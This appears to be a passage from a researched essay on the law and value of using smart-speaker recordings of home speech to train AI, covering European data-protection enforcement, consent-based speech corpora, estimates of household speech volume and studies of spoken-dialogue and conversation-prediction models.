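The fastest response to the 2019 leaks came from Hamburg. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads cross-border cases. That country is Ireland for Google and Apple, and Luxembourg for Amazon. But Article 66 lets another authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. Hamburg's commissioner, Johannes Caspar, started an Article 66 procedure against Google after the Belgian report on its reviewers. This appears to have been the first use of the power, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google ordered to halt human review of voice AI recordings*.

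Accounts differ on whether Google was forced to stop the reviews. The Hamburg data protection authority's annual report, *28. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (HmbBfDI, 2020), states that the authority prohibited them for three months and that Google complied. The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019) reports that Google agreed to a suspension before any formal order. Google said it had told the authority on July 26 that the reviews had already ended. The suspension covered the whole EU, which Hamburg could not have ordered alone.

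As conditions for a restart, Caspar's office also required Google to get users' active consent before storing audio and to warn them about false wakes and unnoticed recordings. The case then led the European authorities to agree to write the guidelines on voice assistants.

Hamburg opened a separate investigation into Facebook's transcription of voice messages (White and Drozdiak, 2019, *Germany Is Investigating Facebook for Transcribing Users' Audio Messages*). Facebook told the authority that the transcription had affected only five people in Germany, and argued that the GDPR didn't apply to its American parent company. The HmbBfDI had meanwhile set up a laboratory to test complaints that phones secretly listened to conversations to choose advertisements. It found no unauthorised microphone use.

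The lead authorities, Ireland and Luxembourg, have done less in public. Neither is known to have fined a company over human review of assistant recordings. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, but over targeted advertising. In early 2020, Caspar complained that a case stalls if the lead authority doesn't draft a decision, and that other authorities cannot make it act. Ireland has since imposed very large fines on technology companies, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023 over data transfers, so his complaint no longer holds in general, though it still seems fair for voice recordings.

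An authority can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, but that power deters little if the authority in charge never opens a case. For Amazon, at the $380 billion revenue cited in the US children's case, the maximum fine would have been about $15 billion, roughly 600 times the penalty it paid there.

French prosecutors don't have to wait for Ireland's data protection regulator, because their investigation of Siri is criminal. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, filed a complaint in February 2025 that drew on the account of Thomas Le Bonniec, a former reviewer. In October 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office confirmed that it had assigned the case to the police's cybercrime unit. Apple says it has never used Siri data to build marketing profiles or sold the data to anyone, but that doesn't address the complaint that people listened to private recordings.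 Prosecutors are not known to have charged the company.

### Emotion in the voice, and the rules in Britain

The EU's AI Act prohibits employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not ban this in the home, but systems that infer emotion from the voice there generally count as high-risk, which means they must be tested and documented. The EU has postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to meet these requirements.

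The act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, so it would apply if a company inferred from the sound of Clara's voice that she was sad, but not if it inferred this from her transcript. The GDPR's rules on health data could still apply in both cases. The EDPB goes further and advises companies not to analyse voices or background sounds for signs of a person's mental state or possible illness.

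The UK kept its own versions of the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules when it left the EU, so most of the analysis of Clara's recording would be similar in London. The EDPB's guidelines no longer bind the British regulator, and the Digital Omnibus will not apply there. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, British organisations can skip the balancing step for a short list of purposes, which includes preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people but not training AI models.

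## How does speech at home differ from web text?

A company could avoid most of these legal problems by training only on web text, the public writing that most large language models are first trained on. The case for using speech from homes therefore depends on what it contains that web text lacks.

People write most web text for readers who aren't in the room and may be strangers. They choose a subject, revise the wording and publish only what seems worth publishing. At home, they talk to someone who can see what they see, remembers what happened yesterday and can interrupt.

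The web contains some transcribed speech. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used a large collection of English web pages that software had labelled by type. Informational descriptions, such as wikis, came to 695 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), advertisements and commercial pages to 421 billion, and discussion forums to 314 billion. The "spoken" type had only 32 billion, about 1% of the total for the nine main types and roughly a tenth of the amount of machine-translated text. It consists of material such as interviews and speeches, in which people talk for an audience. A page can have more than one label, so these shares are approximate, but private conversation can only be a tiny part of the collection.

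### A conversation about a parcel

Suppose Priya and her husband Dan are in their kitchen on a weekday afternoon:

| Line | Speaker | Words | What the words leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priya | "Did you take the thing to the…" | Dan starts answering before she finishes |
| 2 | Dan | "Yeah, this morning." | He thinks she means the empty bottles |
| 3 | Priya | "No, the other one." | She means a parcel |
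| 4 | Dan | "The what?" | He pauses first |
| 5 | Priya | "That. By the door." | She points at it |
| 6 | Dan | "Oh. I thought Thurs… I thought you were doing it." | They had agreed on this last week, or he believes they had |
| 7 | Priya | "It's fine." | Her voice is flat, and it isn't fine |
| 8 | Dan | "I'll go now." | The parcel is his mother's birthday present, and the post office closes in twenty minutes |

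Nobody in the kitchen names the parcel, Dan's mother or her birthday, but Dan would have to name them if he asked about this on a forum, because his readers wouldn't know about any of them.

Much of this exchange is repair, the linguists' term for what people do to fix a misunderstanding. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (Goddard and Gillespie, 2025) describes several forms of it. In line 3, Priya can tell from Dan's answer that he has misunderstood, so she corrects him. In line 4 he asks what she means, and she tells him in line 5. He corrects himself in the middle of line 6. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports that listeners signalled a problem, as Dan does in line 4, in all 12 languages examined, about once every 1.4 minutes.

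Repair is common online too. Goddard and Gillespie examined 3,750 Reddit discussions and found that in 58% of them, somebody questioned or corrected what another person had written. But 45% of these attempts received no reply, so training data from forums will include many unanswered requests for clarification. Someone in the same room is harder to ignore, though Goddard and Gillespie didn't measure how often repair fails face to face.

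Timing also carries information. People usually start speaking 100 to 300 milliseconds after the other person stops. Kendrick (2015), in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, studied 169 cases in which the listener signalled a problem, and found that the signal most often came after a gap of about 700 milliseconds. Dan's pause before "The what?" therefore hints at a problem before he speaks. A recording preserves that pause and the flatness of "It's fine", but an ordinary transcript does not. A text model might still work out from Dan's reply that it wasn't fine.

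### Grammar

Linguists can measure such differences by counting grammatical features. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) counted 67 such features in five kinds of English: everyday conversation, news reports, how-to articles, academic papers and amateur fiction. They then had seven open language models write the same kinds of text from a description of each situation, and compared the results with the human texts.

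All seven models wrote conversation that was less "involved" than real conversation. Involved language has many uses of "I" and "you", contractions and phrases like "I think", whereas informational language has many nouns and long words. The models used longer words than people do, more adjectives before nouns and more abstract nouns such as "arrangement". They also used more phrases like "the man to whom I spoke", as opposed to "the man I spoke to".

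The models came much closer to human writing in how-to articles than in conversation. Nieth and colleagues also included up to three real conversations in the prompt, but this made only a small difference.

We would expect these results from models that learned mostly from writing, but the evidence is indirect because the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions may also make its style more formal. Nieth and colleagues cite earlier work in which a version of Meta's Llama without that training came much closer to human language. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and none was a leading commercial model even then.

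### What people do not bother to write down

Web text gives a skewed picture of how common things are, because people seldom write down what is ordinary. Researchers call this reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects it with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that writers rarely mention grass being green, because readers already know it. It also notes that news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

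Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of objects. Smaller models had tended to exaggerate the reporting bias in their training text, but very large ones such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM overcame some of it without processing any images. Those models are now several generations old, so the lack of facts about colour in web text is a weak argument for recording people at home.

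The better argument for home recordings is that families talk about everyday events that few people write about publicly, such as meals, lost shoes and whose turn it is to drive. A model trained on the recordings would learn more accurately how often such matters come up and how people settle them. The frequencies would still be off, because people are more likely to comment on a late bus than on a punctual one.

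Home speech may be a worse source of physical facts than web text. People rarely tell their partner that the grass is green, and someone who can point to a parcel doesn't need to name it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research which found that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflected the inadequate information about colour in sighted people's language.

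Small children learn from talk at home partly because they can see what it is about. They hear particular words in particular places, such as "toothbrush" in the bathroom, according to *Pitch characteristics of real-world infant-directed speech vary with pragmatic context*. A smart speaker with no camera records the word but not what a toothbrush looks like. Images would teach a model more about how ordinary objects look than audio of people looking at them would.

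### Recordings made with permission

Researchers have few recordings of ordinary talk because transcription is slow and expensive. A rough 2002 estimate was that collecting and transcribing a million words of natural speech costs at least ten times as much as adding a million words of newspaper text to a corpus. Love, Dembry and colleagues (2017) quote this figure in *The Spoken BNC2014* and think the difference has probably grown now that newspapers are online.

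The Spoken British National Corpus 2014 contains 11.5 million words from 668 speakers in 1,251 recordings. Volunteers across the UK recorded informal conversations on their smartphones between 2012 and 2016. Every speaker had to give informed consent before the recording began. The volunteers collected the consent forms and received £18 for each hour of usable audio, but only after every speaker's paperwork was complete. The research team published the transcripts without the audio because it had not yet removed identifying details from the recordings.

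The CHiME-5 collection is smaller but includes audio. *The fifth 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) describes about 50 hours of recordings from 20 dinner parties in real homes. At each party, two hosts and two guests who knew each other well cooked, ate and then sat in the living room. They could talk about anything, and the researchers later silenced some passages that could identify people, as part of the consent process.

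The transcripts contain 98,448 utterances, or about one every 1.8 seconds. Unlike forum comments, the utterances often overlap. *Guided Source Separation Meets a Strong ASR Backend* (2019) reports that at least two people were speaking at once in about 22% of the audio in the largest part of the collection, and in about 40% and 25% of the two smaller parts.

Google paid for the CHiME-5 recordings. *DiPCo* (Van Segbroeck, Zaid and colleagues, 2019) describes Amazon's own version, for which groups of four employees volunteered to talk around a dining table. The ten sessions lasted 15 to 45 minutes each, so the collection is at most seven and a half hours long. Both companies already had microphones in millions of homes, but for dinner conversation that they could share with other researchers, they relied on people who had agreed to be recorded.

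Much longer recordings come from research on how children learn to talk. A small child wears a recorder in a special vest for most of a day, and researchers share many of the recordings through repositories such as HomeBank. *ALICE*, a tool for counting words in such audio, was developed with seven collections of 4- to 16-hour recordings. The families lived in the United States, Britain, Canada, Argentina, Mexico (in a Mayan community) and Papua New Guinea (on an island).

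Parents consent for their children. In *When Do Caregivers Talk?*, a Canadian study of eleven toddlers at home and in daycare, parents also consented for themselves, as did the teachers and daycare directors. Getting everyone's consent becomes difficult when many families are involved. *Growing Up in a Digital World* recorded only on days when the child stayed at home, partly because it wasn't feasible to get consent from every preschool and all the other parents.

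### Requests are not conversation

Assistants mostly record requests, which differ from both web text and family conversation. Barthel, Helmer and Reineke installed Echo Dots in six German-speaking households that were new to assistants, and followed them for seven to ten weeks (*First users' interactions with voice-controlled virtual assistants*, 2023). The 5,502 requests in Alexa's logs averaged 4.23 words, including the word "Alexa".

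In one household studied in detail, 43% of the 468 requests were fragments such as "Alexa, louder", 29% were orders and 22% were questions. Only 3% were statements, and nearly all of those failed. People soon learn which phrases work with a voice assistant, so their requests partly reflect its limits.

The range of topics is narrow too. Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan led a study of about 259,000 commands that 170 Alexa and Google Home users gave between 2015 and 2017. According to a summary published by Mozilla, the most common uses were playing music, searching for information and controlling devices such as lights.

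Children talk to voice assistants differently from adults. For *He Is Just Like Me*, Garg and Sengupta (2020) interviewed 18 American families and studied their Google Home logs. Adults mostly asked for music and home automation, while children mainly made small talk and told the device how they felt. The speech most like real conversation therefore comes from children, whose recordings US law protects most strictly.

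Someone who has forgotten a present might ask in the kitchen, "Alexa, when does the post office close?" A model trained on that request would learn something about how people ask for opening hours, but nothing about forgotten presents or how couples argue over them.

### How much speech would each source provide?

Figures on how much people talk allow a rough estimate for a home with two residents. The best come from studies in which participants wear a small recorder that switches on at intervals, often for 30 seconds every 12 minutes. *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) combined 22 of these studies, with 2,197 participants. Men spoke an average of 11,950 words a day and women 13,349. The psychologist Matthias Mehl, one of the researchers, puts the overall average at about 12,700 in an interview for *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi,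 2026).

The estimate assumes that:

- each resident speaks 12,700 words a day, half of them at home
- the smart speaker makes 100 to 300 recordings a month, as the court figures for Alexa imply
- a request has 4.23 words, as in the six households
- there are one to three false wakes a month, each lasting ten seconds, with a resident talking the whole time at 164 words a minute

The speaking rate comes from ScienceAlert's *Women talk more than men after all and by quite a lot*, which equates 3,275 words with 20 minutes of talk. The share of words spoken at home is a guess.

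| Speech in one year | Words |
|---|---|
| Everything the two residents say | 9.3 million |
| Everything they say at home | 4.6 million |
| Their requests to the assistant | 5,000 to 15,000 |
| Ambient speech in false wakes | 330 to 980 |

On these assumptions, false wakes would record at most about one in every 4,700 words spoken at home. Requests would provide roughly fifteen times as many words as false wakes, but nearly a quarter of the words in requests would be "Alexa". Background voices in requests would add more ambient speech, though there is no published figure for their length.

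Different assumptions would lead to much the same conclusion. Ammari's Alexa users made 18.2 requests a day on the days they used the device, well above the 3 to 10 recordings a day in the court figures. If the two residents made requests at that rate every day for a year, their requests would still total only about 28,000 words.

People may also talk less now. In the 22 studies, the daily average fell by 338 words a year between 2005 and 2019, a total decline of about 28% according to *New paper*, a summary from the University of Missouri–Kansas City. The average for the whole period was 12,700 words, so the 2019 level was probably lower, although Mehl presents 12,700 as the level reached by 2019. There are no data for later years. Even if each resident spoke only 9,000 words a day at home, that would be about 3.3 million words a year per resident.

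A few hundred words from each home can still add up. If half of the more than 600 million Alexa devices are in use, their false wakes could contain 100 to 300 billion words a year, several times the "spoken" part of the web collection. This is an upper limit because many false wakes pick up television, and Amazon may discard recordings that fail its cloud check. Much of the remaining speech would be in fragments of about 27 words, too short to capture people both noticing and resolving most misunderstandings.

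Continuously recording a million homes like this one would yield 4.6 trillion words a year, more than the 2.8 trillion tokens in the nine main types of English web text combined. No company is known to record homes this way. The recorded speech would be far more repetitive than web text, since a family may ask where the keys are hundreds of times a year.

### Whose speech would be missing?

Home recordings would include some people who hardly appear in web text, such as toddlers and adults who can't read or write. They would also give more weight to people who spend a lot of time at home, including carers, retired people and remote workers. Someone who lives alone might make plenty of requests but would contribute little background conversation. Deaf people who sign to each other would be missing from the audio.

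Talkative people would dominate a dataset of speech recorded at home. Among Tidwell and colleagues' participants, the quietest spoke fewer than 100 words a day and the most talkative more than 120,000. A company that trained on everything it recorded would get more words from someone that talkative than from 1,200 people as quiet as the quietest participant. It could limit how much it used from each speaker, but it would have to tell the speakers apart, which may require making voiceprints.

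Even careful research collections have gaps. For the Spoken BNC2014, Love and colleagues accepted whatever volunteers sent in, then advertised to under-represented groups. The advertising helped recruit older speakers, but people in routine and semi-routine jobs were less willing to take part, even for money. The collection also has few speakers from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, and it covers only native speakers of British English. In the original BNC, from the early 1990s, children under 15 spoke only about 6% of the words, although that project set targets for each age group.

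The word counts have similar limits. Mehl notes that all the participants came from Western, individualistic societies, so the household estimate may not apply elsewhere.

Requiring consent from everyone in a home can exclude whole households. Garg and Sengupta asked every family member for permission, and told the children that they could refuse even if their parents had agreed. Some otherwise suitable families couldn't take part because one member would not share the logs. In the remaining families, every member agreed to be recorded, and these families may also talk differently from others. Smart speakers avoid this bias because they require only the account holder's acceptance, and so record people who might have refused.

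### Talking while a recorder is running

People who know about a microphone may watch what they say. The CHiME-5 hosts and guests were told to behave naturally, but they wore microphones in their ears and had six recording devices with cameras around them. Families often talk over music or television, but the participants couldn't have either on because the researchers wanted to avoid recording copyrighted material.

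In studies of children, the choice of day matters too. *Tracking Acquisition of Language in Kids (TALK) study protocol* asks families to record on a typical weekend day, when both caregivers are around and nobody is ill. This leaves out rushed weekday mornings and nights when a child has a fever. According to the protocol, families are also less likely to change their behaviour with a small recorder at home than on a visit to a laboratory. This is plausible, but it is given as a reason for choosing the method, not as a measured result.

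Barthel and colleagues let participants delete any Alexa recording before handing over the rest, and Ammari's users took personal information out of their logs. These protections mean that research on requests probably understates how private some of them are. Ordinary users seldom edit their histories, and only about 11% of the people Ammari surveyed had viewed or deleted entries in their logs.

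The wearable recorders in the word-count studies partly solve this problem. Participants agree to several days of recording but don't know when the device is on, so they would have to stay on guard all day to hide anything. Many probably stop trying, but researchers can't easily check this because they would need to compare the recordings with secret ones of the same people.

People who have lived with a smart speaker for years may also forget it is there. A false wake at such a moment may record more natural conversation than any of the research collections, but from people who never agreed to take part.

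## What do models learn when they are trained on everyday speech?

Researchers could measure the value of home speech for training by comparing a model trained on web text with one trained on the same amount of recorded family talk. Recordings of families are hard to obtain lawfully, so most experiments have used substitutes, such as phone calls, day-long recordings of small children and dialogues that people wrote. These experiments suggest that a model can learn the timing of conversation from a few thousand hours of talk, but still depends on text for most of its knowledge and reasoning. There is much less evidence on whether everyday speech teaches a model about people.

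### Timing learned from phone calls

Assistants such as Alexa and Siri have traditionally waited for a silence before answering. Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling*, point out that silence is a poor sign that someone has finished speaking, because people's pauses within a turn are longer on average than the gaps between speakers.

Researchers, most of them at Meta, built a model called dGSLM to learn the timing of conversation from sound alone, without any text. They used the Fisher collection, about 2,000 hours of English phone calls with each caller on a separate channel. Software turned each channel into a sequence of codes, one for every 20 milliseconds, drawn from a set of 500. Two linked copies of a network, one for each caller, then learned to predict the next codes.

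For comparison, the team built a cascade, in which a speech recognition model transcribed the calls, a text model learned from the transcripts, and a synthetic voice read out what the text model wrote. Both systems then continued real conversations:

| Measure | Real calls | dGSLM | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping speech per minute | 3.6 s | 5.8 s | 0 s |
| Gaps between speakers per minute | 4.4 s | 2.9 s | 5.3 s |
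| Pauses within a turn per minute | 5.5 s | 3.6 s | 0 s |
| Laughs per minute | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Naturalness, rated 1 to 5 | 4.23 | 3.70 | 2.38 |
| Meaningfulness, rated 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 2.48 | 2.70 |

The cascade's zeros are partly a result of its design. Its transcripts alternated strictly between speakers and left out any remark that fell entirely inside the other person's turn, so it had no overlap to learn from. Still, many text-based assistants work similarly. dGSLM sounded far more natural, but what it said made little sense. The researchers blamed the small amount of training data and the very short units of sound.

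To learn when to speak, a model needs both sides of a conversation. In one version of dGSLM, the two copies of the network could not exchange information, and the dialogues it generated had 10.7 seconds of gaps per minute, more than twice as much as real calls. Requests to a voice assistant would teach a model little about how people take turns, because the other side is a machine.

### What speech models still need text for

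*Moshi* (2024) describes a much larger model from the Kyutai laboratory that can listen and speak at the same time. Its developers started with a text model called Helium and trained it on 7 million hours of readily available audio, most of it in English. Half of the training batches in this stage contained only text, so that the model would not lose what it had learned from writing. The developers then trained it on the Fisher calls, 170 hours of other two-channel conversations and more than 20,000 hours of synthetic speech.

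Moshi also predicts the text of its own speech just ahead of the sound, a technique called Inner Monologue. Testing it with and without this text stream shows how much the words matter:

| Spoken questions answered correctly | Moshi | Moshi without the text stream | Helium, from typed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 26.6% | 9.2% | 32.3% |
| Llama Questions | 62.3% | 21.0% | 75.0% |
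| TriviaQA | 22.8% | 7.3% | 56.4% |

Moshi still needed its text stream after training on 7 million hours of audio. It also scored well below Helium on TriviaQA, whose questions are often long and oddly constructed. The developers suspect that their conversational fine-tuning data contained few such sentences. If they are right, adding more everyday speech would not help with these questions.

Moshi's timing was realistic, however. At one setting, its simulated phone calls had 4.1 seconds of overlap per minute, compared with 3.3 in real ones, and 4.5 seconds of gaps, compared with 4.2.

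Newer models have narrowed the gap between speech and text without closing it. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same questions as text and as speech, and all four did worse with speech. One of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, answered 72.7% of a set of reasoning questions correctly from text and 59.9% from speech. Most of the difference came from puzzles about who in a chain of people is lying. On these it scored 89.6% from text and 52% from speech, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

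The order reversed when the answer depended on how something sounded, such as its stress, pauses or emotion. On 2,420 such questions, Qwen2.5-Omni did 34.3 percentage points better with the audio than with text alone, although part of that gain came from how it formatted its answers. Hearing the audio would help with a remark like Priya's "It's fine."

Closing most of the gap between speech and text performance may not take much audio. The model in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reduced the gap to an average of 0.7%, and it used fewer than 300 hours of speech in the training stage where it learned to match a text model's answers. The gap was wider on harder reasoning tasks for every speech model tested.

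### Words from text, rhythm from people

Many developers now rely on text for the content of speech and on recorded conversations for its timing. In *SLIDE* (2025), GPT-4o wrote the dialogue and a model trained on the Fisher calls supplied its timing. A larger model, described in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), started with 530,000 hours of examples that its developers derived from written text. They used Fisher and one other collection of real conversations for natural rhythm.

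Commercial products divide the work in a similar way. GPT-Live, a voice model OpenAI introduced in July 2026, can listen while it talks and say "mhmm" at suitable moments. It passes harder questions to a more capable model. Developers can pair the voice model with other models and tools in the same way, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. OpenAI has not disclosed what audio it used for training.

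Backchannels, short acknowledgements like "mhmm", are a useful test of what real talk adds. In *PersonaPlex*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Moshi on 2,250 hours of synthetic dialogue. For the public release, they added 1,217 hours of real calls from the Fisher corpus to improve its backchannels and emotional responses. The model then produced about 2.5 backchannels a minute instead of 1.5, but their timing was no closer to people's. The team also changed the synthetic voices and the software that produced them, so the real calls may not explain the whole increase. Moshi had already been trained on Fisher, so the experiment can't show what synthetic dialogue alone would teach.

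Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, found that full-duplex models learn when people give backchannels (short responses such as "mm-hm") but seldom give them. The internal states of PersonaPlex and a smaller model predicted when a person would give one. The researchers added a small component that uses these states to trigger backchannels at the right moment. Listeners judged these backchannels to be as good as real ones.

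The largest collection of real conversation in these experiments is in Hindi. For *Human-1*, Singh, Dhir and colleagues (2026) paid 14,695 people to hold unscripted conversations in pairs, and recorded 26,000 hours. They retrained Moshi on these recordings and had 130 native speakers compare its speech with real continuations of the same conversations. The listeners had no preference in 66.9% of comparisons. They judged 85% of the model's replies to be human-like, but only 53% to fit the conversation and 42% to be complete.

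The team also tested Human-1 against four commercial systems. Its backchannels came closest to human timing, with a distance of 0.795 on a scale where 0 means identical. GPT-Live was only slightly further away, at 0.822, and neither was very close. Although Human-1 was trained on thirteen times as much conversation as dGSLM, its next reply after a user interrupted scored only 0.56 out of 5 for relevance and quality. Every commercial system scored above 4.8.

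These results weaken the case for using home recordings to teach timing, and so does the way smart speakers record. Fisher and the Hindi collection keep each person on a separate channel, whereas a smart speaker picks up everyone together. Software can separate the voices, but it makes mistakes, especially where people talk over each other. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) describes pre-training on audio separated this way. The result lacked natural overlaps and backchannels, so the developers added 344 hours of two-channel dialogue.

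Much of this evidence, though, depends on one collection, Fisher, which five of these models learned from. Its organisers paired callers at random and gave them a topic. Strangers discussing a set topic probably interrupt each other less than a couple making dinner, and they have no shared history that would let them leave things unsaid. A model could therefore match the timing of Fisher's conversations and still get the timing of a family's conversations wrong.

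### Learning from a child's surroundings

Small children learn to talk from far less language than any commercial model uses, and most of it is everyday speech. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tried to give a model a similar experience by training it on video from a camera worn by one young child, together with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. The model learned to match some everyday words with the right pictures. It received the words as text, so it didn't have to do the hard task of recognizing them in a noisy room.

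Models that learn from sound are usually trained on speech that is easier to learn from than everyday speech. *Analysing the Impact of Audio Quality* (2023) uses a model of infant learning by Marvin Lavechin and colleagues, which learns by predicting the next moments of speech. The model was trained on English and French audiobooks. In work published in 2024, Lavechin and colleagues also used day-long recordings made around children. The simple version of their model had adapted to its native language when trained on audiobooks, but it failed to do so when trained on these recordings. It succeeded only after they made it focus on speech and ignore differences between voices and rooms.

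An hour of home audio may teach a model less than an hour of clean speech, partly because much of it contains no talk. If two residents together say 12,700 words a day at home, at 164 words a minute, they talk for about 77 minutes, or only 8% of a 16-hour recording, whereas an audiobook is almost all speech. People at home also talk from another room, over the television or at the same time as each other.

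Self-supervised training makes these problems worse because its target is the recording itself. A model can reduce its error by predicting the hum of a dishwasher, just as it can by predicting a vowel. It may use part of its limited capacity to model the echo of a particular kitchen instead of speech.

But clean speech is better only for some purposes. Nguyen and colleagues trained one version of the component that turns sound into codes on 2,000 hours of phone calls and another on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks. They then tested how well each version told similar speech sounds apart when different people said them. Each version did better than the other on the kind of speech it was trained on. On phone calls, the error rate was 8.4% for the phone version and 12.6% for the audiobook version. On audiobooks, it was 14.7% for the phone version and 4.7% for the audiobook version. The phone version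 was therefore better by only about 4 percentage points on phone calls and worse by 10 on audiobooks, despite having twice as much training audio. These differences can't be attributed to noise alone, since phone calls are also more casual than audiobooks and have a narrower range of frequencies.

Home recordings are clearly better training data for processing children's speech. *BabyHuBERT* (2025) reports that an earlier model, trained on 4,300 hours recorded around American children under five, did substantially better on such tasks than models trained on adult speech. BabyHuBERT itself was trained on 13,000 hours in several languages. *BabAR* (2026) compares these two models with standard ones trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, so the amount of audio differs as well as the type. Similarly, in Amazon's 2019 results, a million hours of audio from Alexa devices helped most in difficult acoustic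 conditions, so home audio is most useful to companies whose products need to work in homes.

### Transcribed speech against written text

Other experiments compare only the words, not the sound. In the BabyLM Challenge, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, a limit based on an estimate of all the speech around a growing child. Two adults who together say 4.6 million words a year at home would take almost 22 years to reach it.

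According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the organisers made their collection mostly from transcribed speech because most of the language a hearing child takes in is spoken. Only about 5% of the collection was speech addressed to children, because they had fewer than 10 million transcribed words of it. In later editions this share rose to about 30%.

If everyday speech were especially good for learning language, models trained on it should do better than models trained on the same amount of writing. The results are mixed. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) summarises several comparisons:

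- In one, models trained only on speech to children did slightly worse on a grammar test than similar models trained on Wikipedia.
- In another, which presented the speech in an order inspired by children's development, the models beat Wikipedia-trained ones by more than 10%.
- A third found Wikipedia better in English, German and French.
- A fourth found that books from Project Gutenberg were generally better for grammar, while speech to children was moderately better on some tests of individual words.

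Overall, training on speech to children does not consistently help language models learn syntax (*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, 2025). The winner of the 10-million-word track in the third challenge used no speech to children, although 58% of its training data was other transcribed speech (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026).

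Models trained on writing probably do well on grammar tests because writing is more varied than speech. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) compares two spoken and two written collections of equal size, and the written ones have longer sentences and a wider vocabulary. A model trained on them has more chances to learn constructions that people seldom use when talking at home.

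These models are very small, and their results may not carry over to a model trained on trillions of words. The tests also mostly measure grammar, so a model trained on family talk could learn a great deal about what people want, forget and argue over without scoring higher on any of them.

### Predicting what people will say and do

Some researchers test a model's knowledge of people more directly, by asking it to predict what a person will say next. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) used 11,118 dialogues about everyday subjects such as work, school and leisure. People wrote these dialogues to resemble daily conversation, so they are not recordings of real speech.

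The researchers trained a small model with 3 billion weights in several ways, then asked two human judges to choose between the model's next line and the real one in 100 conversations. Judges with no preference would choose the model's line 50% of the time.

| Training | Average log-probability of the real line (closer to 0 is better) | How often judges preferred the model's line |
|---|---|---|
| None on these dialogues | −3.56 | 36.5% |
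| Imitating the real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning first, rewarded when this made the real line more probable | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Pleasing an AI judge, without reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Pleasing an AI judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

In one conversation, a mother was talking to a sick child. The model trained by imitation generated the reply "Maybe you should go to the doctor," as if the child could go alone. The model trained to reason before replying generated one in which the mother says she will call the doctor and stay at home. That reply differed from her actual words, but a mother might well have said it.

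The models in the bottom two rows of the table were trained on the same dialogues as the others but became worse at predicting people, because the judge rewarded long, accommodating answers. A company could therefore collect millions of hours of family talk and see little benefit if it then trained the model using a method that favours a helpful, agreeable style.

In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) see this style as a main reason chatbots imitate people poorly. They collected 62 public datasets with 21.4 million interactions, including Reddit discussions, film dialogue, psychology experiments and people's chats with AI systems. They trained models on this collection before any training as an assistant. This first stage raised the 8-billion-weight model's average score on 23 tests of human-like behaviour from 26.9 to 41.1. After further training, the model came first or tied for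 first on 8 of the 23 tests, more than any leading commercial model.

However, training on conversation didn't teach models everything. Zhou and colleagues divided their data into five groups: conversation, social skills, reasoning about minds, role-play and judgement. They trained a small model on each group and tested it on the others. Its perplexity there was typically 1.5 to 2.7 times that of the model trained on the group being tested. Higher perplexity means a model is worse at predicting the real human response. This suggests that even a very good sample of family conversation would leave a model weak at some of the other abilities.

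The models also needed information about who was talking. Where the data didn't include this, the researchers had another model write a short description of the speaker's role, goal and style. Removing these descriptions from the training data made a small model's perplexity 13% worse. A ten-second recording from a false wake comes with no such description. Months of recordings from one home would reveal most of this information, but collecting them would intrude far more on the people who live there.

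Other models learn from what people do. Zhou and colleagues describe Centaur, trained on 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and Socrates, trained on 2.9 million responses from social science studies. Participants in such experiments choose from defined options, so researchers can check a prediction exactly. They can rarely do this with family talk, because people announce plans and then change them.

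None of these projects compared recorded home speech with an equal amount of web text, so they can't show how much home speech would add. They also tested models more on types of people, described by occupation or personality, than on known individuals. A model that can predict what a tired parent might say may not be able to predict what a particular parent will say.

### Would home speech give a truer picture of people?

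People seldom publish the ordinary parts of their lives, so speech recorded at home might correct the picture of everyday life that a model gets from web text. There are at least three replies to this argument.

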